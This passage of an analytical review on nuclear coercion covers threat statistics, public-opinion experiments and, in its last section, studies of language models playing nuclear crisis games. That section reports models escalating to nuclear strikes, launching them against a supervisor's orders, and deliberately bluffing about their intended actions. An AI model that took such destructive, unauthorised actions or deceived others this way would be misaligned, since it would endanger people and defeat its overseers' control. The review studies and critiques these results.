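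Crisis data can also mix victories won by coercion with victories won by brute force. Many studies treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American crisis victory, but the threat failed by Schelling's standard, because Saddam Hussein rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to drive his army out.

Still, if owning a large arsenal lets a state get its way without threatening anybody, a study of crises might detect this, while a study of threats could not. The Congo case is a poor example, but better ones may exist.

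Counting threats involves awkward decisions too. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data count Suez, the doubtful Soviet success, twice, once for Britain and once for France. They code the Soviet demand that China negotiate in 1969 as a failure because China complied only after some minor fighting. Recoding all three cases would give nine successes instead of ten, which hardly changes a rate based on about 50 cases. Three changes among Kroenig's 26 confrontations would matter much more.

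The two studies also overlap very little. Only seven of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists were made against another nuclear state. Three succeeded: the Soviet threat to Britain over Suez, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and an American demand in 1970 that the Soviet Union stop building a submarine base there. The four failures were three Soviet threats to China, two in 1969 and one in 1979, and an Indian threat to Pakistan in 2001. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10 to about 80 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data therefore provide a good deal of evidence about nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones, but almost none about the crises Kroenig studied.

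Even these small numbers overstate the evidence, because some events are counted more than once. The NATO ultimatum over Sarajevo in 1994 counts as three successes, for the United States, Britain and France, and the demand over Kosovo in 1998 counts as three failures. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their results barely change if they keep only the main challenger in each joint threat. Kroenig's data similarly count the Cuban missile crisis as both an American victory and a Soviet defeat. The same few countries also keep reappearing. The United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union for the first three decades of the Cold War, and throughout that time it also had the larger economy and the stronger navy. With so few confrontations, it is very hard to tell which of these advantages explains the outcomes.

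### Conquest, punishment and shared risk

To explain their result, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a target is likely to give way if the challenger could simply take what it wants, or could punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. A challenger usually wants territory, the release of hostages or a change of policy, and a nuclear strike might destroy the disputed city or kill the hostages. A strike could help in some cases, such as against troops dug in around a canal, but a great power normally has conventional forces that can do the same.

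Carrying out a nuclear threat would hurt the state that made it, even if the target couldn't retaliate. A state that used nuclear weapons to win a dispute could expect sanctions, isolation, new alliances against it and more countries building their own. A government might accept all that to survive, but states that make such threats are rarely fighting for survival. They have often lived for years with the situation they want to change.

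Several failures fit this explanation well. North Korea would have lost little by promptly releasing the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran would have lost little by freeing the embassy hostages in 1979. Both refused, even though the United States could have destroyed them. In 2001 the Afghan government refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, and nuclear weapons would not have helped find him.

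But the argument about the consequences of using nuclear weapons applies mainly to a deliberate strike, and brinkmanship needs only a shared risk of nuclear war. *Standoffs* answers that leaders seldom try brinkmanship because they dislike giving up control. To test this, Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at how often challengers mobilised troops or made some other show of force. Nuclear states did so in about 78 percent of cases and non-nuclear states in 74 percent. Challengers that had nuclear weapons when their targets did not did so in 75 percent of cases, the same rate as all other challengers.

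Equal rates of mobilisation don't mean equal danger, though. A show of force could have led to nuclear war when Soviet forces threatened China in 1969, but not in the 1995 dispute over islands between Eritrea and Yemen, which the dataset includes. Brinkmanship theory predicts that a given step is more frightening between nuclear powers, so they could take the same number of steps as other states and still exert more pressure.

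Better evidence comes from the 41 failures. Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two of them, the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 and the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–2002. This supports their claim that leaders avoid brinkmanship, but it also leaves too few attempts for the statistics to show whether it works. Most of the other targets had no nuclear weapons, so there was no risk of mutual nuclear disaster to manipulate.

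Some indirect evidence suggests that visible risk helps. Using a looser standard, which counts full compliance as success even if the challenger has used force, Sechser found that threats backed by a show of force succeeded half the time, while those without one succeeded one time in eight. But governments probably mobilise when they are already serious about a threat, and the target might have recognised that anyway, so the difference may not be due to the show of force frightening the target.

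### Successes that leave no threat to count

A selection effect arises when the process that determines which cases researchers can see also affects the result they are measuring. Suppose states make public threats only when quieter pressure has failed. The numbers below are invented.

| | Nuclear states | Non-nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Opponent gives way to quiet pressure | 60 | 30 |
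| State makes a public threat | 40 | 70 |
| Opponent gives way to the threat | 8 | 21 |
| Success rate of public threats | 20% | 30% |
| Opponent gives way at either stage | 68 | 51 |

In this example, nuclear weapons help a great deal, because states that have them win 68 disputes and states without them win 51. But a researcher who looked only at public threats would see a success rate of 20 percent for nuclear states and 30 percent for others, and might conclude that the weapons are useless. The rate is lower for nuclear states because the opponents who were easiest to frighten gave in before any public threat, and only the stubborn ones were left to threaten.

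A similar effect may apply to conventional power. Sechser found that challengers with higher military spending than their targets succeeded 36 percent of the time, while those with lower spending succeeded 60 percent of the time. He argues that giving way to a powerful state is especially damaging to a target's reputation, so the target has more reason to stand firm. An equally plausible explanation is that targets who fear a powerful state settle before it threatens them. Whatever the reason, a low success rate among strong challengers is weak evidence that the source of their strength gives them no leverage.

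Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to address this problem in several ways. They checked whether nuclear states fail because they pick harder fights, and found that they pick easier ones. Territory or leadership was at issue in 51 percent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. They looked at high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately and found no consistent nuclear advantage in either. They also used a model that estimates both whether a state will make a threat and whether the threat will succeed, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than other states to make threats.

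Only some of this addresses the problem shown in the table. The opponents there are stubborn for reasons unrelated to the issue in dispute, so comparing issues would not reveal their stubbornness. The nuclear states in the table also make *fewer* public threats, which is consistent with the finding that nuclear states don't make more. The joint model is meant to address the problem more directly, but it can correct only for causes of threats that researchers have measured.

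Sechser and Fuhrmann's most useful check came from territorial disputes in which one side acquired nuclear weapons partway through. Because the dispute was already on record, a quiet concession after the weapons arrived would show up. They say these cases make them more confident that they haven't missed hidden successes. Downes and Glaser doubt that governments could hide concessions large enough to matter, which is another reason to doubt that the table describes what actually happened. A selection effect of the size shown there is possible, but nobody has found the thirty extra quiet victories it would require.

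### What Beardsley and the authors still dispute

In the exchange among Trager and colleagues, Beardsley raises a different selection effect. States choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and those that do may be unusually ambitious or may have struggled to get their way before. If so, a state that wins 20 percent of the time with the bomb might have won only 10 percent without it, and comparing it with ordinary states would hide the improvement. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this idea novel and worth exploring, but they doubt it. They say China built its bomb mainly because it feared American nuclear threats, and did not begin a coercive campaign after its first test in 1964. They say Britain, France, Israel, South Africa and India don't fit the pattern either.

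Beardsley also points out that a state with more leverage is likely to ask for more. Suppose a non-nuclear state demands one island and a nuclear state demands two. If each succeeds four times in ten, the nuclear state gains twice as much with the same success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that nuclear states don't generally make larger demands, and point to the same comparison of stakes. But that comparison is a crude measure of a demand's size. Demands to leave a border outpost and to hand over a province both count as territorial, so nuclear states could be asking for more within each category without this appearing in the data.

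His third objection is that failing to find a relationship in a statistical test doesn't prove that there is none. This is weaker than it sounds against the main comparison. A rough calculation from the raw rates, treating every pair as independent, puts the success rate of nuclear states between 25 percentage points below that of other states and 1 point above it. That leaves little room for a large undetected advantage in the threats that states actually made, so selection is a bigger worry here than chance. The objection is much stronger for threats between two nuclear powers, because seven cases are too few to rule out even a large effect.

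Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have handled selection badly. In their view, the nuclear balance should affect the outcome only when the threat surprises the target, as it did over Cuba. If they are right, a regression that pools surprise threats with other threats mixes cases where the balance matters with cases where it doesn't, and the result depends on how many of each the researcher included. This would explain why careful researchers got such different results. But Downes and Glaser have only ten cases, too few for most statistical methods to be of much use, so they rely on case studies to show the mechanism at work.

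### What the numbers say about compellence and deterrence

The data on compellence are most informative about demands that a nuclear state makes of a country without nuclear weapons. In these cases, having nuclear weapons brings no visible advantage once a threat is public, and the best attempts to find a hidden advantage have failed. This is a reason to doubt that a new nuclear power would start dictating to its neighbours. It gives little guidance about a crisis between the United States and Russia or China. Kroenig's result for such crises is suggestive, but it rests on a few confrontations and on doubtful codings, such as that of the Congo.

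The threat data cannot measure deterrence because Sechser excluded deterrent threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann rely on theory and other people's research when they write that nuclear weapons may still be useful for deterrence. Kroenig's crises do include deterrence, since a state can achieve its basic goals by keeping what it already has. If states with larger arsenals do win more often, some of those wins may come from successful defence, and his tenfold estimate would then overstate how well a larger arsenal works for changing the status quo.

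Nina Tannenwald, another reviewer in the discussion by Trager and colleagues, thinks the sceptics should doubt deterrence too. If the consequences of using nuclear weapons make compellent threats hard to believe, they should also weaken deterrent threats against countries without nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991, although Israel had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that their theory may apply to deterrence too and leave the question to future research. Such attacks prove that nuclear deterrence can fail, but not how often, because none of these datasets include the attacks it prevented.

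## What experiments with people show

Experiments avoid the selection problems found in studies of past crises, because the researcher decides who faces which threat. If two randomly chosen groups read about the same crisis and only the wording of the threat differs, any real difference in their answers should come from the wording. The drawback is that the participants are in no actual danger.

Most of these experiments are about nuclear use, not threats. Respondents typically read a description of a war and say whether they would approve of a nuclear strike. Their answers matter for threats because a target has little to fear from a government whose citizens and officials would never accept a strike. But approval of a strike doesn't show whether a threat would have worked or whether making it would have been right.

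### The nuclear taboo

In 1999 Nina Tannenwald described the taboo as "a de facto prohibition against the use of nuclear weapons", combined with an expectation that breaking it would have awful consequences. According to *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025), she found that American decision-makers felt strong public opposition to nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that this was one of the main reasons they held back in conflicts with North Korea, China and North Vietnam.

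If something is taboo, changing its costs and benefits doesn't easily change people's belief that it is wrong (Washington Monthly, *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo*, 2011). Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this on the American public by varying how useful a nuclear strike would be. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few features of a taboo. Attitudes depended mostly on whether the weapon would be effective.

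Two of them, Sagan and Valentino (2017), then tried a harder case in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. Just after the Second World War, 85 percent of Americans approved of dropping the atomic bombs on Japan, and by 2015 only 45 percent did, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan and Valentino suspected that the polls gave a misleading impression of a growing taboo, because none of them had made people choose between killing foreign civilians and losing American soldiers.

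In July 2015 they put that choice to a representative sample of Americans. Participants read a news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf, Congress had declared war, and the president could either send troops to march on Tehran or launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city (Stanford News, 2017). In the ground attack, 20,000 Americans would die. The strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in one version of the story and two million in another. According to Sagan, 60 percent approved of the strike in the first version and almost 60 percent in the second (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

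Something that most people approve of is not unthinkable to them. But the respondents don't seem to have weighed harms against benefits very carefully, since twenty times as many deaths made no detectable difference to their answers. They apparently gave great weight to the lives of American soldiers and very little to those of Iranian civilians.

### Replications and objections

In the main follow-up studies, which Smetana and colleagues review, support for nuclear use depended heavily on the scenario. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded people of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians, and support for bombing the Iranian city fell. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells reduced support by vividly describing what a nuclear explosion does. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko asked Americans, Japanese and South Koreans about North Korea and found little support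 for a nuclear strike, even in response to a nuclear attack.

The North Korean results may reflect fear of retaliation rather than a taboo, because North Korea has nuclear weapons and the Iran of the experiments did not. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments run since 2019 with variations of the Iran scenario. It concludes that people have no general attitude to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on the context and on the person answering.

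Other critics criticize the method. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such studies use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They instead ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using statements Donald Trump had made about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that the survey literature has theoretical flaws that limit what it can explain about why states have not used the weapons. One difficulty is that people who think a strike would fail and people who think it would be monstrous both tick "disapprove".

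The experiments refute the claim that Americans find nuclear use unthinkable under any circumstances. They provide much less evidence about whether a taboo restrains presidents and generals, which was the main part of Tannenwald's argument.

Experiments also bear on Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument that other countries would punish a state for carrying out a nuclear threat. American officials expected something like this in 1950, when NSC 68, a policy document quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that many more people abroad would doubt it was just. Joshua Schwartz ran experiments in the United States and India that varied which country carried out a nuclear strike. As he reports in Lawfare, support was no lower when an ally or partner struck than when the respondent's own government did, and it ranged from 37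 to 54 percent. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Friendly countries might therefore condemn a strike less than sceptics of nuclear coercion assume, at least if the target cannot retaliate in kind.

### Whether the public punishes a bluff

Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that even a vague nuclear threat limits a leader's later choices. If a president hints at nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack and the attack comes anyway, the president may feel forced to use nuclear weapons to save face. Sagan called this the commitment trap.

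Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf tested the idea in 2023. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites their work as evidence that only explicit threats carry a penalty. The 1,001 American participants read that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In one version, a fictional president only announced the intelligence. In a second, the president promised an overwhelming response, with "all military options" on the table, and in a third, threatened to use the nuclear arsenal. North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

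When the president used conventional weapons, participants who had read the vague threat approved as much as those who had read no threat, while those who had read the explicit threat approved significantly less. Participants who had read the vague threat disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a conventional one. Neither threat increased support for using nuclear weapons.

So vague threats do not seem to create the trap, at least with the public. Leaders can drop them without losing popularity, which helps explain why leaders prefer them but also gives targets a reason to take them less seriously. However, the president in the story bombed North Korea in every version, and voters might be harsher on a leader who made a threat and then did nothing.

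Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether people condemn a nuclear threat less than a nuclear strike. Such a test would have one group judge a leader who threatens a strike and gets what he wants, and another judge a leader who carries out the same strike. The nearest evidence comes from the North Korean experiment, in which respondents disapproved more when the president followed the same vague threat with a nuclear strike, so people evidently care whether the strike happens. But respondents were asked how well the president had handled the crisis, and they could think a threat both skilful and wrong.

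### How a threat affects the people it targets

Few studies look at the people being threatened. Wucherpfennig et al. surveyed Germans about Russian nuclear threats and arms for Ukraine. Many thought the threats credible, and those who did were less willing to send modern weapons. Moscow would want this effect, but the researchers had little success in changing people's views of the threat experimentally. The link could therefore exist partly because people who already opposed the deliveries were readier to believe the threats.

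In *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner asked 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy to choose repeatedly between two strategies for supporting Ukraine, with the details of each varied at random. People were 9 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it carried a 10 percent risk of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine than if it carried none. The drop was 10 points if a strategy involved 16,000 Ukrainian civilian deaths rather than 4,000, and 11 points if it involved giving up all the land that Russia held in 2023.

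Nuclear risk is therefore one of several considerations that matter to Western publics. Rudolph and colleagues contrast this with surveys by Janina Dill and others, who found that a substantial majority of Ukrainians would fight on "at any cost" and accept the risk of nuclear escalation. This fits the earlier explanation that a country that stands to lose its independence has a high critical risk.

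Schwartz and Horowitz tested the wording of a threat by asking 800 British adults in September 2023 to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, because Russia could detect them. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so.

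After the vague warning, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after the explicit threat. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The explicit threat also had drawbacks for Russia, because it made participants more willing to increase defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

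This is the clearest experimental evidence that a nuclear threat can make the target's public more willing to concede, though the threat changed the minds of only about one person in eleven. The experiment may also exaggerate the difference, because everyone read the explicit threat second and could see what had changed. In a follow-up to the North Korean experiment, Americans thought a nuclear response was only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference could have been due to chance. However, that vague threat promised devastation, while Putin's vague threat mentioned only radar and satellites.

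### Threats backed by a machine

The explicit threat in the Estonian scenario came in two versions, assigned at random. In one, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russian artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In *Delegating Destruction*, the final version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain that they wanted to know whether removing the human decision commits a leader to the threat more convincingly.

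They repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 British adults, leaving out the sentence about who had the final say, and in October 2024 with 117 members of Parliament. The table gives the effect of automation compared with a nuclear threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
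| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28% against 26%) |

In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia or on their support for military spending.

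Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of a mistaken launch could add to the pressure on the target to back down. The critical-risk formula implies that it would reduce this pressure. A mistaken launch can happen even if NATO stays behind the line, so a greater chance of one makes giving in more dangerous and weakens the assurance on which the threat depends. Automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by about 12 points and of not crossing it by about 13, so under the formula it should have given people almost no extra reason to concede. The first sample still became less willing to cross the line, so people may not follow the formula's logic, or may simply find the machine frightening.

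The MPs' response is harder to explain, because they became less willing to fight even though they didn't think a nuclear strike was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or that they thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The advantage of automation is uncertain, because there were only 117 MPs and the results differ between samples. The scenario also leaves out the main practical difficulty for a real government, which is convincing its opponent that it has actually switched the system on.

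### Officials and wargames

The public doesn't decide whether to launch, so some researchers have studied people closer to the decision. Smetana and colleagues surveyed 103 British MPs and 826 American and British government employees who work on policy. Participants played the national security adviser in a crisis. Their country's leader had publicly threatened a nuclear response, and Iran had then attacked the country's troops with nerve agents, killing at least 4,700. Some participants then read a poll in which 81 percent of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and others read one in which 81 percent opposed it.

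In another scenario, Pakistan had used four tactical nuclear weapons against Indian forces despite a warning from India's prime minister. Participants judged how likely India was to retaliate with nuclear weapons, again after reading a poll that showed either strong support for doing so or strong opposition.

| | US employees | UK employees | British MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran, public opposed | 34% | 26% | 19% |
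| Same, public in favour | 57% | 42% | 35% |
| Think Indian nuclear retaliation likely, Indian public opposed | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Same, Indian public in favour | 82% | 83% | 77% |

In the Iranian scenario, participants considered whether to carry out a nuclear threat that had failed. When the public was against it, only about a fifth to a third of participants were likely to recommend doing so. Every participant read that the leader had made the threat, however, so the study can't show whether making it increased the pressure to strike. The Indian results suggest that a government's threats are more believable when its citizens appear to support them. Public opinion made less difference in a third scenario, in which North Korea had used nuclear weapons first.

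Wargames put participants under more pressure than questionnaires do, because players have to argue with colleagues and respond to an opponent's moves. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials took part. The players held back from nuclear attacks partly to avoid nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations and thought conventional weapons would work better.

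Two of these reasons are purely practical. Concern for reputation is closer to a taboo, since it suggests that the players expected others to condemn nuclear use. The records may also leave out some of the players' moral discomfort, because people can make a moral choice without describing it as one, as the title of *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) suggests. The paper examines games that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran in the 1950s. Many of the people involved had fled or lived through the Second World War, and they did not treat nuclear war casually.

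The difference in restraint between officials and the public may partly reflect the situations they faced. Officials in Cold War games often faced an enemy that could destroy American cities, while the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey faced a country that could not strike back. Experienced players do not always hold back, either. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, whose players included military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

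### From imagined crises to real ones

*Politically Unthinkable* argues that nuclear weapons are used in scenarios, but have not been used in practice since 1945, because scenarios tend to leave out the political difficulties of crossing the nuclear threshold. The survey about Iran, for example, presented a simple choice with known casualties on each side. A real president would not know the numbers, would hear from allies and generals, and could look for other options.

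Participants also have little reason to answer as they would act. The MPs in the Estonian experiment put the chance of a nuclear strike at nearly 40 percent, yet on average they leaned towards crossing Putin's line. By the critical-risk formula, anyone who would accept those odds must think that abandoning Estonia is at least 40 percent as bad as a nuclear attack on Britain and its neighbours. A few MPs may believe that. More likely, many of them wouldn't act on the figure they gave, or those who wanted to fight gave much lower figures than the rest.

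Experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to absolute levels of support. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 comparisons between elites and the public, which found that the same treatment moved both groups in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. But other studies have found large gaps between the two groups in support for using nuclear weapons. It is therefore reasonable to infer that explicit threats frighten leaders somewhat more than vague ones, but not that a president would have a 60 percent chance of bombing an Iranian city.

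No experiment can ethically recreate the exhaustion, humiliation and rage that may make brinkmanship dangerous. Even a leader's reaction to a realistic exercise is an uncertain guide to how that leader will behave. Richard Nixon sat through a briefing on the American nuclear war plan and a test exercise. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that Nixon "obviously worries about the lightly tossed-about millions of deaths", and Henry Kissinger concluded that Nixon would never push the button, according to the Star Tribune. Yet Nixon ordered the nuclear alert of October 1969.

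## What language models do when they can threaten or strike

Armed forces have begun to use language models for intelligence analysis and planning. These AI systems are trained on text and can give advice or play a role. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model could still shape the advice those humans receive.

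Researchers can also use models to replay a crisis hundreds of times and record every threat and response, which they cannot do with archives or surveys. But a model is in no danger from a nuclear strike, and any restraint it shows comes from its training and instructions, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do.

The first experiments date from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Even in neutral scenarios, only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the models escalated because they had learned from scholars who write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate.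 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in twelve newer models. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

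### Payne's crisis game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the best-known experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the superpowers around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but its army is smaller than Beta's, which has 140 divisions.

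Each turn has four steps:

1. Each model assesses the situation and its opponent's honesty, and predicts the opponent's next move.
2. It announces a signal, which is the move it says it will make, and privately chooses an action, which may be different.
3. The program reveals both actions at once, so neither side can react until the next turn.
4. The side that took the more escalatory action gains territory, and a bigger gap between the two actions brings a bigger gain. A lead of five points wins the game.

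The models choose from an escalation ladder, a ranked list of 30 options. Eight are concessions, up to complete surrender. The top rung is a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models receive descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne uses to score them. On his scale, returning to the start line is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, a tactical strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

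Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose an action worth 125 or more, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Twelve of the games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40.

The timing of signals limits what the game can show about threats. According to the appendix on how models decide, an opponent sees each signal only on the following turn, alongside the action that went with it, although elsewhere Payne describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. A signal that arrives with the action can't deter the opponent's move that turn, but it can build or damage the sender's reputation. The models also made conditional threats, which could affect later turns.

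### Strikes, threats and the 95 percent

The percentages in the first four rows of this table are shares of the 14 sides each model played, counting both sides when it played itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic threats (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
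| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games won against the other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The study produced headlines that Panda and Reddie (2026) call alarming in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, and most of the alarm came from one number. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London, Payne's own university, applied the same figure to signalling in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Both versions come from the paper. Payne writes in his results that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games and that tactical use was less common, but in a later passage on the nuclear taboo he writes that 95 percent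 of games saw tactical use.

The figure for signalling matches the table. Only one of the 42 sides never reached that level, so both sides reached it in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent.

The figure for nuclear use is less certain. Payne counts every action worth 450 or more as nuclear use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. A game in which one side went straight to such a threat would be counted even if nobody had fired a weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that seem to have come before any nuclear strike, so an actual strike probably occurred in between 17 and 20 games, which is still very high.

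All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the instructions, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The other two cases were accidents in which the program raised GPT-5.2's choice to all-out war, from a final warning in one game and from several tactical strikes in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice in these games. The final warning resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, because GPT-5.2 only threatened a strategic attack, and a random error made it happen.

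Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider revealing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

### Bluffs and concessions

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had signaled. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the pattern comes from his scale, which counts an action as matching a signal if the two are less than about 50 points apart. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so signaling limited sanctions (20) and then launching limited air strikes (60) would count as a match. Nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart, so almost any departure from the signal counts as a mismatch.

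Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it often described its unpredictability as a tool, much as Nixon did with his madman theory. But Payne's instructions had described Beta's leader as unpredictable, so the idea came at least partly from them. Unpredictability didn't help Gemini much, since it won only a third of its games against the other models.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action a model took was returning to the start line, which accounted for 6.9 percent of moves. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to capitulate. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a concession loses ground and no negotiated settlement can make the loss worthwhile. The game lacks the assurance that Pauly considers essential to coercion.

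### How often opponents backed down

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely worked, and supports this with several rates that measure different things.

| What the opponent was responding to | Number of cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any action worth 125 or more | 268 | 25% |
| Actions worth 450 or more, main text | Not given | 18% |
| Actions worth 450 or more, appendix | 28 | 14% |
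| Conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y") | 285 | 27% |

The 25 percent figure is higher because it includes responses to signalling alone. The 18 and 14 percent figures appear to measure the same thing, and Payne does not explain the difference. In the appendix, Payne counts 4 retreats in 28 cases, or 14 percent. Five retreats would be 18 percent, so the two figures may differ by a single case.

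These rates are a poor measure of deterrence. Payne counts a conditional threat as a failure if the opponent "maintained" its level of escalation, but the threat may have deterred an opponent that goes no further. Suppose one side warns that it will use nuclear weapons if the other crosses a river, and the other stays on its own bank and keeps shelling. The threat has worked, but it would count among the 73 percent that failed. Judging compellence also requires knowing how often opponents stepped back after purely conventional moves. If they did so only 10 percent of the time, then 25 percent would suggest that nuclear pressure helped.

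Payne also says that nuclear escalation worked as compellence, because it gained territory even though opponents seldom backed down. In Schelling's terms this is closer to brute force. The program automatically awards territory to the more escalatory side, whether or not the opponent is frightened or gives way, so even a threat that nobody believes can gain territory.

### What a deadline changed

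GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and reached the tactical threshold on only one of the six sides it played. When it played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. With a deadline, it reached the tactical threshold every time and won six of eight games. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two of six games against other models after winning all six of its open-ended ones. In several of those losses, it had taken GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness.

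Payne suspects that OpenAI's training is responsible, though he acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside the company. Developers reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and this may have made GPT-5.2 so reluctant to escalate that it would do so only when facing certain defeat. Even then it tried to limit the damage, for instance by restricting its strikes to military targets.

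The deadline games also had different scenarios. In two of them, the model's state or government faced destruction, so higher stakes could explain some of the change. But GPT-5.2 also turned to nuclear weapons in a dispute over mineral deposits, where national survival was not at stake. Payne adds that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, the model stayed restrained even when told that survival required striking first. Both observations suggest that the deadline mattered.

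A deadline that ends the game also removes the threat of retaliation. In the minerals game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In a real war, the enemy could still strike back after the deadline. The result shows that GPT-5.2 responds to the end of a game, but not that it would advise a nuclear strike because an ultimatum was about to expire.

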